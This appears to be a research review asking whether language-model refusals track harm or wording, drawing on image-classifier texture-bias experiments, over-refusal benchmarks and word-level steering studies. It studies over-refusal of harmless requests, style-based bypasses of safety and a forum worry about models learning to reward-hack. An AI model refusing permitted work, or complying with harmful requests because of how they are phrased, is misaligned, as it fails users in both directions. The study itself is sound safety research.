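# Do language models refuse because of harm or because of wording? A comparison with texture bias in image classifiers

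## How refusal is trained, and why image classifiers are a useful comparison

A large language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large amount of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer most requests but decline a few, usually including requests for help with fraud. This is called refusal, and developers have to train models to do it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe requests helpfully, so later versions had to learn to refuse them.

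A refusal can depend on what a request asks for and the damage an answer might do, but also on how the request is put, including its vocabulary, grammar, format, tone or language. In ordinary use, harmful requests usually sound harmful, so seeing a model refuse one reveals very little about whether the harm or the wording mattered. Research on image recognition ran into the same kind of problem. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reported that standard image classifiers go by an object's texture, whereas people go by its shape.

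### How a model learns to refuse

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Safety training, which usually combines several methods, comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

The simplest method is imitation. Developers pair requests with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals, and train the model to make those answers more probable. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model to predict these choices as a score, then trains the language model to make its own high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and, as *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes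 it, treats the task as a classification problem. Developers can also reward the model directly for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

These methods need not tell the model why it should refuse a request. The model gets a request and a signal about which answer was right, and any feature that separates the requests to refuse from the requests to answer in the training set will reduce the error. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that fine-tuning on human preferences reinforces shallow behavioural dispositions for this sort of task.

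Some evidence suggests that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. Trained refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that models without safety training gave harmful answers less often when they had to continue from a refusal phrase placed at the start of the answer. Training can therefore make a model look mostly safe by making the opening phrase likely, and in the safety-trained models of the time, most of the measured change was in the first few tokens. These findings don't show which features of the request make the opening phrase likely.

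When a commercial product refuses a request, the refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. Many providers run such classifiers, called guard models, to label requests or responses as safe or harmful. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and counted 794 blocks by the provider's classifier and 790 refusals written by the model. A study that combines the two counts is measuring two systems.

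### Classifiers, cues and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cow" or "sheep" for a photograph. A cue is any feature of the input that the classifier can use to choose a label. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the green background is a cue, as is the animal's body. A classifier that has learned to detect grass will label most of those photographs correctly but fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule of this kind a shortcut. It works on the training data because the cue happens to accompany the label there, and it fails on data where the cue does not.

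Text classifiers can use shortcuts too. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studies a controlled case in which a classifier can use an actor's name to classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable before it has processed the rest of the review.

To produce an answer, a language model has to sort requests into those it will help with and those it won't. This sorting can go wrong in the same way as an image classifier's labeling, although the model writes a whole answer rather than outputting a label.

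### Two errors and the tests for them

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Harmful compliance is the opposite error, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A report of any such rate should include the number of tries, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. For six models, Jordan repeated refused but harmless requests four more times. Between 2 and 15 per cent of these requests, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers, and looser counting rules gave higher figures.

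A model can avoid complying with harmful requests by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusing by refusing nothing, so tests need both harmful and harmless requests, preferably in similar words. For example, XSTest pairs a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with one about how to kill a person. The first is harmless despite its violent verb. Two requests that share most of their wording but differ in whether they are harmful form a contrast pair.

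XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, each a single English sentence written by hand. The safe prompts come in ten types of 25 prompts each. Some use figures of speech or words with a second, innocent meaning. Others set a violent act in a video game, or ask about a historical atrocity or the definition of an alarming term. Still others concern discrimination against groups that make no sense as targets, or the private details of fictional characters.

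In the first results, from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. It was running with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with an explicitly safe setting, such as a game or a sport, though in most of these refusals it recognised the setting. Mistral's 7B model without a safety instruction refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it fully refused fewer than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

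OR-Bench is the larger and more automated successor. Cui and colleagues had one language model generate harmful seed requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five prompts meant to sound risky but be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and the 80,000 that a majority judged safe became the dataset. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that several of the largest or newest models refused, and the benchmark adds 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so in most models of 2024 greater safety came with more over-refusal.

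In a check against expert labels, the voting models let through 16 per cent of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, under 2 per cent of the finished set would be toxic. That is tolerable for the full 80,000. But the hard subset keeps only prompts that several models refused, and mislabelled harmful prompts would tend to end up there, so some refusals on it are probably correct.

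XSTest leaves current models little room to improve. In August 2026, the six models that Jordan tested refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of its safe prompts, but they refused 6.2 to 32.8 per cent of the prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, not counting blocks by providers' classifiers. Researchers still use the two benchmarks together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages their results into one over-refusal score. Developers also report both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Anthropic, for example, says Claude Opus 5 keeps a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

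A low score on both errors is good for users, but it doesn't show whether the model is responding to harm or to wording. Röttger and colleagues say explicitly that their test has "negative predictive power", meaning that failing it reveals a weakness but passing it doesn't establish a general strength.

### The comparison in four claims

The case for treating refusal like image classification consists of four claims, which can fail separately.

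1. **Two cues go together in the training data.** Photographs of elephants nearly always show both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin. For refusal, the matching claim is that harmful requests in safety training mostly come in recognisably harmful wording. Röttger and colleagues suspected this of Llama 2: words like "killing" may have occurred mainly in unsafe contexts during its safety training and rarely as a figure of speech. They could not check, because Meta had published no details of the data.

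2. **The model leans on the cue that is easier to learn.** Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation method favours simple functions anyway. Texture is easy for an image network because it is everywhere. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explained in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. A single alarming word is local in a similar way, whereas harm often depends on the whole request.

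3. **Tests drawn from similar data do not reveal this.** Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout. Once the shapes moved to other corners it fell to random guessing, because it had learned position. A refusal test made of bluntly worded harmful requests and blandly worded harmless ones would have the same defect, since a keyword filter could pass it.

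4. **Training data that separate the cues change which one the model follows.** Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same network design on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the photographs in which texture no longer went with the object, and it learned to use shape. More data of the old kind would not have been enough: shortcuts rarely disappear merely because a dataset grows. The claim for refusal is that safety training on suitably varied wording would move a model towards harm.

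The second claim is the least certain when applied to language. Image classifiers of the 2018 type learned only from labelled pictures, whereas a language model is pretrained before safety training. It may therefore already represent harm in a form that is no harder to use than a word, so which features are easy to use depends on what the model has already learned. Pretraining does not always prevent a model from relying on individual words, however. BERT, an early pretrained language model, could pick the right side of an argument at better than chance by detecting the word "not".

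On the fourth claim, there is at least direct evidence that editing training text can give a word a new effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture in which "okay" often opened worked reasoning. When forced to begin its answers with "Chicken", the model solved 2.4 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before retraining on the edited mixture and 37.2 per cent afterwards. This shows that such conditioning is possible in language models, but not that it explains refusal, because the cue was the start of the model's answer and the behaviour was reasoning. A shorter case study by the same team links different opening words to distinct patterns of refusal and compliance, and those patterns to different types of training text.

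Refusal also differs from image classification in ways that no experiment can remove. People agree that a cat with an elephant's skin is a cat, but they agree much less about which requests deserve refusal, and developers set different limits for different products. The wording of a request can also be legitimate evidence of what the user intends, whereas the grass in a photo of a cow is never part of the cow.

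### Surface cues in text and the links between the fields

Researchers have studied vocabulary more than any other surface cue, and register (poetic, technical, casual) is closely related to it. Format is another cue. *When Style Breaks Safety* examines whether models comply with harmful requests more often when asked to answer in a particular style, such as a list, that has nothing to do with the harm. Position can matter too. Li, Yu and colleagues, in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that models trained to resist malicious instructions rejected harmless content much more often when it came late in the prompt. The other cues usually listed are grammar, tone and the choice of language.

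Several safety papers now use vocabulary from the image work. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, apply it to guard models, which performed significantly worse when the distribution of keywords changed. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies it to the safety training of reasoning models, focusing on trigger words and formatting. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, cite the 2020 shortcut paper and ask how much refusal depends on individual words rather than on what the prompt requests.

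Several rules may fit a network's training data equally well. Contributors to alignment forums have argued over texture bias because they disagree about the more general question of whether the data or the network's built-in preferences decide which rule it learns. One forum post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports that classifiers trained on two correlated features usually follow the stronger one. The post raises the concern that a model that receives the instruction to hack only when code looks hackable could learn to hack whenever code looks that way, whether or not it is told to.

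The full procedure for image classifiers is to build inputs in which the two cues conflict, show them to models and to people, express the preference as one ratio, then retrain on data that separate the cues and measure again. No published study appears to have done all of this for refusal. The closest is *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), which studies vision rather than refusal. It gives models that handle both pictures and text the original kind of conflicting image, and finds that the wording of the question can change how much they rely on shape versus texture.

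The existing evidence on refusal is therefore a patchwork, and it has left room for three views:

- Refusal follows wording: a model refuses when a request resembles, in its words or form, the requests it learned to refuse.
- Refusal mainly follows harm: a model responds to what an answer would make possible, and wording matters chiefly as evidence of that.
- Models recognise harm, but wording decides whether the recognition leads to a refusal.

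## Texture and shape in image classifiers

The comparison with refusal rests largely on one experiment. Before 2018 many researchers assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by their shape, as people do. The standard design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image and passes the results through many layers. On the usual account, early layers pick out edges, and later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and then into whole objects. Some results did not fit this account. CNNs could still classify images whose overall shape had been thoroughly scrambled, but did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and drop its texture.

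Geirhos and Michaelis began by removing one cue at a time. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and chair, and made greyscale, black silhouette and edge-drawing versions of them. They also collected 48 pictures of texture alone, such as patches of animal skin or, for man-made things, many of the same object grouped together. People and four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) then classified all the pictures. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Both people and networks recognised nearly all the original, greyscale and texture pictures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

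Dependence on texture could explain this result, but so could the training data. The networks were trained only on photographs, and a network can fail on a line drawing simply because the drawing looks unlike anything it was trained on. A better test needed fairly natural-looking images in which texture and shape indicated different answers.

### The cue-conflict test

Style transfer can make such images by adjusting a new picture until it has the contours of a content image and the surface statistics of a style image. With a cat as content and elephant skin as style, the result is a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. This is a cue conflict, an input in which two cues point to different answers, so the model's answer shows which cue it follows. Geirhos and Michaelis made five images for every pairing of the 16 shapes with the 16 textures, 1,280 in total. They left out of the analysis the 80 images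 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Participants saw each image for about a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to stop the brain from processing the image further. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer, and the instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The study had 97 participants and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, but ten people took the main conflict test.

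The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = correct shape answers ÷ (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

People scored 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 63.9 per cent of its confidence to Indian elephant, most of the rest to a lemur and a black swan, and almost none to any kind of cat.

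The ratio excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there are many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran the same test on their own ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network's answers matched the shape on 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture on 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias was 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5 per cent. On about 40 per cent of the images, its answers matched neither.

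Several checks support the contrast between people and networks. A second group of participants, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as the first group had. A third group, told to ignore shape and name the texture, found this very hard, and their shape bias was still around 70 per cent, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* Deeper, wider and more compact networks all leaned towards texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

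The size of the gap between people and networks is less certain. When Geirhos and Michaelis filled an object's silhouette with a conflicting texture, people still relied on shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that many of the style-transfer images show one cue more clearly than the other.

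### Repainting the training images

Networks may rely on texture because it is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Evidence for this comes from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of the image and cannot relate distant parts to one another. A patch of 9 by 9 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide, can show fur but not the outline of a dog. With patches of that size, a BagNet still ranked the right class among its top five for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs (top-5 accuracy).

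To build Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and Michaelis repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the photograph's label. One dog might have the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer predicted the class, while the outlines mostly remained. They used a faster style-transfer method than for the test images, because the slower one would have taken far too long on all of ImageNet. Using two methods also meant that a network could not do well on the test merely by learning one method's quirks.

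The BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, so the task was harder but still feasible for a network that could use the whole image. A BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels still scored 48.9 per cent, which shows that the repainting left some local cues in place.

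On the conflict images, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22 to 81 per cent after training on Stylized-ImageNet. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape. The network designs and labels stayed the same, so the change in the pictures is the most likely explanation. The comparison with refusal depends most on this result.

The network trained on repainted photographs reached 82.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on ordinary ones with no further training, while the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 per cent on repainted ones. Features that detect fur or feathers are of little use once every animal has the texture of a painting, but an outline helps with both kinds of image.

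According to the appendix, the networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results. The network that scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs may therefore have done so partly because of that earlier training. This order of training also makes the experiment more like safety training, which comes after pretraining.

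### What the change cost and what it improved

Training only on repainted images reduced the network's top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (the share for which its single best guess was right) from 76.13 to 60.18 per cent. Texture is a good cue for most photographs, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. A network trained on repainted and ordinary images together, and then on ordinary photographs only, slightly outperformed the original. Geirhos and Michaelis called this network Shape-ResNet.

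| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary photographs | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network in the second row of the table has the shape bias of 81 per cent, but a different network, in the fourth row, has the best accuracy. The two figures therefore do not show that a network can prefer shape this strongly without losing accuracy.

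The object detection score measures how well a system built on each network finds and outlines objects in photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection. Mixed training raised the score by three to four points, but training on repainted images alone did not improve it.

In one set of robustness tests, Geirhos and Michaelis gradually distorted photographs with noise, lower contrast, filtering and other changes. The network trained on repainted images classified almost all of these more accurately than the ordinary one, and often came close to people, though it had never trained on any of the distortions. The exception was blur. The suggested reason is that paintings are full of fine detail, so the network may have come to rely on sharp edges, which blurring destroys.

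The last column of the table comes from a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption. Training on repainted images alone gave no overall gain on this benchmark, because errors fell for noise but rose for brightness changes, image compression and most kinds of blur. Mixed training reduced errors on 13 of the 15 kinds. Shape bias changed along with these gains, but that does not establish that it caused them.

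### Where the preference for texture comes from

Geirhos and Michaelis concluded that the texture bias came from the training data rather than the network's design. Hermann and colleagues tested that conclusion in more detail and mostly agreed.

They first asked whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label, and compared how quickly and how well the networks learned. The cleanest version used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter (the texture) form a different large letter (the shape), and both are equally recoverable in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and in less time. This is evidence against the idea that CNNs can't use shape, or use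 it only as a last resort.

Part of the texture bias comes from random cropping, a routine training step unrelated to the choice of photographs. Engineers usually show the network a random crop of each image, which can cover as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarge the crop to full size. This form of data augmentation produces varied training examples from a fixed set of images, but it also cuts most of the outline off many objects while leaving their texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried. In ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

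Other kinds of augmentation had the opposite effect. Colour distortion, blur and noise each made texture less dependable and raised shape bias by about 6 to 11 points. The effects were cumulative, and combining all three with larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 62.2 per cent without any repainted images in its training data. Top-1 accuracy again fell, this time to 71.1 per cent.

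The training objective made a smaller difference. Hermann and colleagues first trained some networks on a task other than naming objects, then added a classifier on top.

- A ResNet-50 that learned to tell which way up an image was had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for ordinary training.
- One that learned to match altered copies of the same image, a method called SimCLR, reached 37.0 per cent. But a network with ordinary labels and the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably did most of the work.
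- A third objective, which also required the network to match versions of an image, lowered the figure to 14.4 per cent.

Shape bias also varied with architecture. Among 16 strong ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system had a shape bias of only 20.3 per cent. Replacing convolution with attention, the central mechanism of language models, hardly changed the result (20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the comparison network). With every objective and architecture in these comparisons, the network answered by texture most of the time.

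So "the data" has to include both what the photographs contain and how the training procedure changes them before they reach the network. For refusal, the equivalent would be to look at how developers select, rewrite and format safety examples, as well as which harmful requests they include.

### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

A network can represent a feature without using it to classify images. Hermann and colleagues tested for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information the activations contain. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary ImageNet training, ran the conflict images through them, and trained one probe to predict the shape and another to predict the texture. Random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

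At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probe for shape was right 77.9 per cent of the time and the probe for texture 65.6 per cent. In ResNet-50, the probe for texture did better, at 80.9 per cent against 66.2 for shape. Both networks' answers matched the shape on fewer than one image in five, even though the probes could recover it from most images. Shape became harder to recover in the final stages of both networks, which suggests that these stages discard some of the information about it.

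Comparing a probe with the network's own output is not entirely fair, because the probe learned from conflict images labeled by shape, while the network's training never required it to separate shape from texture. A successful probe shows that shape information is available in the network, but it doesn't show that the information would be useful for the network's own task.

An image classifier can rely on texture while still representing shape in a form that a very simple probe can extract. A language model would need a similar arrangement if it detected harm but refused based on wording. If a model complies with a harmful request in unusual wording, that therefore does not show that it failed to detect the harm.

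### Newer vision models

Later image models rely more on shape, some much more. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, list a shape bias of 87 per cent for ViT-22B, a very large Google model, and 60 per cent for a large version of OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify images, scored 99 per cent, slightly higher than people.

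Wolff and colleagues explain Imagen's high shape bias by its preprocessing, which shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes fine texture. Other researchers had suggested that the bias came from learning to generate images rather than only label them. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent without retraining, but its accuracy across a wider set of distorted images fell from 78 to 72 per cent. A model can therefore show a high shape bias because texture was removed from its input, even if it hasn't learned to prefer shape.

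Blurring images during training can also increase shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that were blurred, faint and nearly colourless at first and gradually became clearer and more colourful, following a schedule based on human visual development from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the strongest version of this schedule raised shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent. A milder version raised it to 70 per cent and made the model about two points more accurate than ordinary training did, so increasing shape bias need not reduce accuracy. Gradually increasing the contrast contributed much more than gradually reducing the blur.

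Lu and colleagues also tested shape with scenes whose elements, such as buildings or clouds, are arranged to form a bird or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of cases. One trained on repainted images did so in 14.3 per cent, a small improvement given how much this training raises the score on conflict images. The network trained on the infant-like schedule reached 36.2 per cent. Repainting seems to have taught networks to use contours without teaching them much about how the parts of a scene fit together.

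Adding language moves image models somewhat towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in image models trained with language guidance. Vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures, also tend to favour shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested 23 of them on the original conflict images. When choosing from a list of the 16 categories, most scored between 53 and 74 per cent. GPT-4V scored lower, at 47.9 per cent, and no model came near the human 96 per cent. Two models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored within a point of their counterparts without it, so this training did not by itself bring their results closer to those of people.

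The language part of these models also influenced whether they answered by shape or by texture. The three models that the study examined closely gave nearly all the probability to a single answer, even though the encoder's output contained both cues. In one of them, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7 per cent of cases. Rewording the question moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49 and 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. Models were easier to push towards texture than further towards shape.

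Those models are now old. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current open models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5, on seven other conflicts between visual cues. The conflict most similar to texture versus shape sets the coarse structure of one image against the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with between 42 and 60 per cent for four of the models. Those four models therefore still differ from human vision, at least on this related cue.

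Another of the seven conflicts put a written word over a picture of a different object. People named the object in 67.5 per cent of cases. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did so in 93.4 per cent, while Qwen3.5 models ranged from 29.4 to 96.5 per cent. Instructions to report either the word or the object worked almost perfectly, but instructions to attend to coarse structure or fine detail worked much less well. Probes suggested that this was because several of the cues that models did not readily follow when prompted were only weakly readable in the encoder's output to the language model. An instruction can change which cue a model follows only if information about that cue gets far enough into the model for the instruction to affect how it is used.

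## The view that refusal follows wording

This view predicts that changing an alarming word will change how often a model refuses, even if the request stays the same. It also predicts that a harmless request will draw nearly as many refusals as a harmful one if both contain the same alarming words. Experiments published in 2026 support both predictions to some extent, mostly for single words.

Zhang and colleagues published the most thorough of these experiments in November 2026. They used eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and one small model each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They developed their procedures on the 4-billion-parameter version, Qwen3.5-4B, and then checked the main results on the other seven. In most tests, they measured a model's refusal rate for each prompt by having it answer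 the prompt ten times. Another language model counted an answer as a refusal if the assistant said in any sentence that it could not, would not or was not allowed to do what the user asked.

### Adding one alarming word

The insertion test started with 1,353 harmful prompts. The researchers kept the 321 that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80 per cent of the time, so that the refusal rate could rise. The model refused these 39 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then added one word, unrelated to the request, at the start, middle or end of the prompt and changed nothing else. The word came from a list of 99 words associated with harm.

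In a separate chat, the researchers asked the model to name the word that had got into the prompt by accident. The main results cover only the prompts for which the model named the correct word with a probability above 90 per cent. Refusal of these prompts rose by 31 percentage points when the word was at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. Including all 321 prompts hardly changed the figures. So the word raised refusal even though the model could tell that it did not belong.

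All eight models had answered 130 of the prompts at least some of the time. Adding a word to the end of these prompts raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. The two smallest Qwen models could rarely name the added word, so there is no evidence that they knew it was out of place.

The prompts were already harmful, and the stray word did not make them more harmful. A model that refused based only on harm should have refused just as often without the word.

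The model probably takes the stray word into account when interpreting the request, contrary to what that argument assumes. Zhang and colleagues also added ten words with especially strong effects to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B had refused less than 1 per cent of the time. Refusal rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the model addressed the added word as part of the request.

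The model may be misreading the request as harmful and refusing for that reason, which would fit the view that refusal follows harm. A person who received a question ending with the name of a violent crime might also assume the crime was relevant. The separate chat doesn't rule out such a misreading, because the question there told the model that one word was an accident, and the original prompt didn't. The insertion test can't distinguish this explanation from the view that refusal follows wording.

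### Swapping one word for a synonym

The replacement test avoids this problem because the prompt contains no stray word to misread. For each model, Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench that the model refused. They deleted each word in turn to find the one whose removal moved the model's internal state furthest from refusal, then replaced that word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Another language model supplied the synonyms, and all eight models received the same rewritten prompts.

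Swapping the most influential word in each prompt lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Swapping a word with little influence changed refusal by at most 2 points, so editing alone did not cause the drop. The drop was smallest in Llama-3.2-3B, which refuses few harmless prompts to begin with. Swapping an average word would have much less effect than swapping the most influential one. Even with the most influential word swapped, the models still refused most of the prompts they had refused before.

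The synonym result answers the objection only if the edited prompt is still the same request, which is hard to guarantee because a milder word often describes a milder act. Zhang and colleagues had two further language models, from different companies, compare the original and edited prompts. One classified 61 per cent of the swaps as preserving the request, and the other 79 per cent. For swaps of uninfluential words, the figures were 86 and 97 per cent. By these classifications, a substantial share of the synonyms changed the request.

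Among the pairs that both judges accepted, the swap still lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. This partly answers the objection, since single words do affect refusal when the prompt contains nothing stray and the request stays the same. But the effect is smaller than in the headline figures, no human has checked the synonyms, and the two judges disagreed on a fifth of all the pairs they compared.

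Wording can also be evidence of what a user intends. A model might therefore refuse the harsher of two prompts more often without making a mistake about the request, even if both prompts meant exactly the same thing. But for prompts as innocent as these, a model that based its refusals on harm should give this evidence very little weight.

### How different words produce the same shift

The same researchers examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to see whether different alarming words work the same way. They took the activations from a late layer, at the last two positions before the answer begins.

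They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had an alarming word and a neutral word of the same length, and they added each word to the end of each prompt. For every combination of prompt and pair, they subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the alarming version. This removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of having an extra word at the end. They then split each difference into four parts:

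difference = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

The shared part is the average difference over all 2,304 combinations. The prompt part is the average for one prompt minus the shared part, and the word part is the average for one word minus the shared part. The interaction is what remains, the effect specific to a particular word in a particular prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, at the first of the two positions, the shared part made up 30 per cent of the total squared size, the prompt part 32, the word part 15 and the interaction 23.

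The shared part was twice as large as the word part, so whether a prompt contained an alarming word mattered more than which word it was. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction. The other three were names of weapons and had the weakest effects on refusal. But the prompt part and the interaction together accounted for 55 per cent. The response to an alarming word therefore depends heavily on the rest of the prompt, which a simple keyword filter would ignore.

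The shared part is a refusal direction, meaning that shifting a model's activations along it makes refusal more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. In 95 per cent of the unseen combinations, the alarming word shifted the activations the expected way. Larger shifts tended to go with larger rises in refusal.

They also moved the activations along this direction directly, without adding any words. A shift of one and a half times the average raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models, while random shifts of the same size changed it by at most 2. This is good evidence that the shift causes refusals.

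The direction affected over-refusal much more than the refusal of harmful requests. When the researchers moved Qwen3.5-4B the other way along it, by three times the average shift, refusal of hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by 21.5 points, from 88.6 per cent, while refusal of the benchmark's toxic prompts fell by only 4.1 points, from 98.6 per cent. Either something else keeps the model refusing toxic requests, or the model is so far from answering them that a shift of this size makes little difference.

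### Predicting refusal from a word

Zhang and colleagues used the direction to score 71,583 words. They added each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused and measured how far the word moved the activations towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Two halves of the prompts produced almost the same ranking.

They then tested whether the scores predict refusal. They chose 40 words from across the scale that they had not used to find the direction, and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the top 1 per cent of the scale raised refusal by 37 points. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the other seven models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

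This is probably the best evidence for the wording view. The scores roughly predict how much a word will raise refusal in new prompts, whatever the request. The eight models also share some of this sensitivity, as 60 words were in the top 1 per cent for all of them.

Words that suggest a good reason for asking also had little effect on refusal. The researchers chose 24 words, in six groups, that they expected to make refusal less likely, including some about education and professional work. None of the groups clearly lowered refusal, and one raised it. If refusal depended on the user's purpose, some of these words might have lowered it, although one word at the end of a prompt is weak evidence of purpose.

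Other results fit the view less well. When the researchers rescored the words on 40 plainly harmless prompts, the new ranking correlated only 0.32 with the old one. The word "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. A word's score therefore depends partly on the prompts in which it appears.

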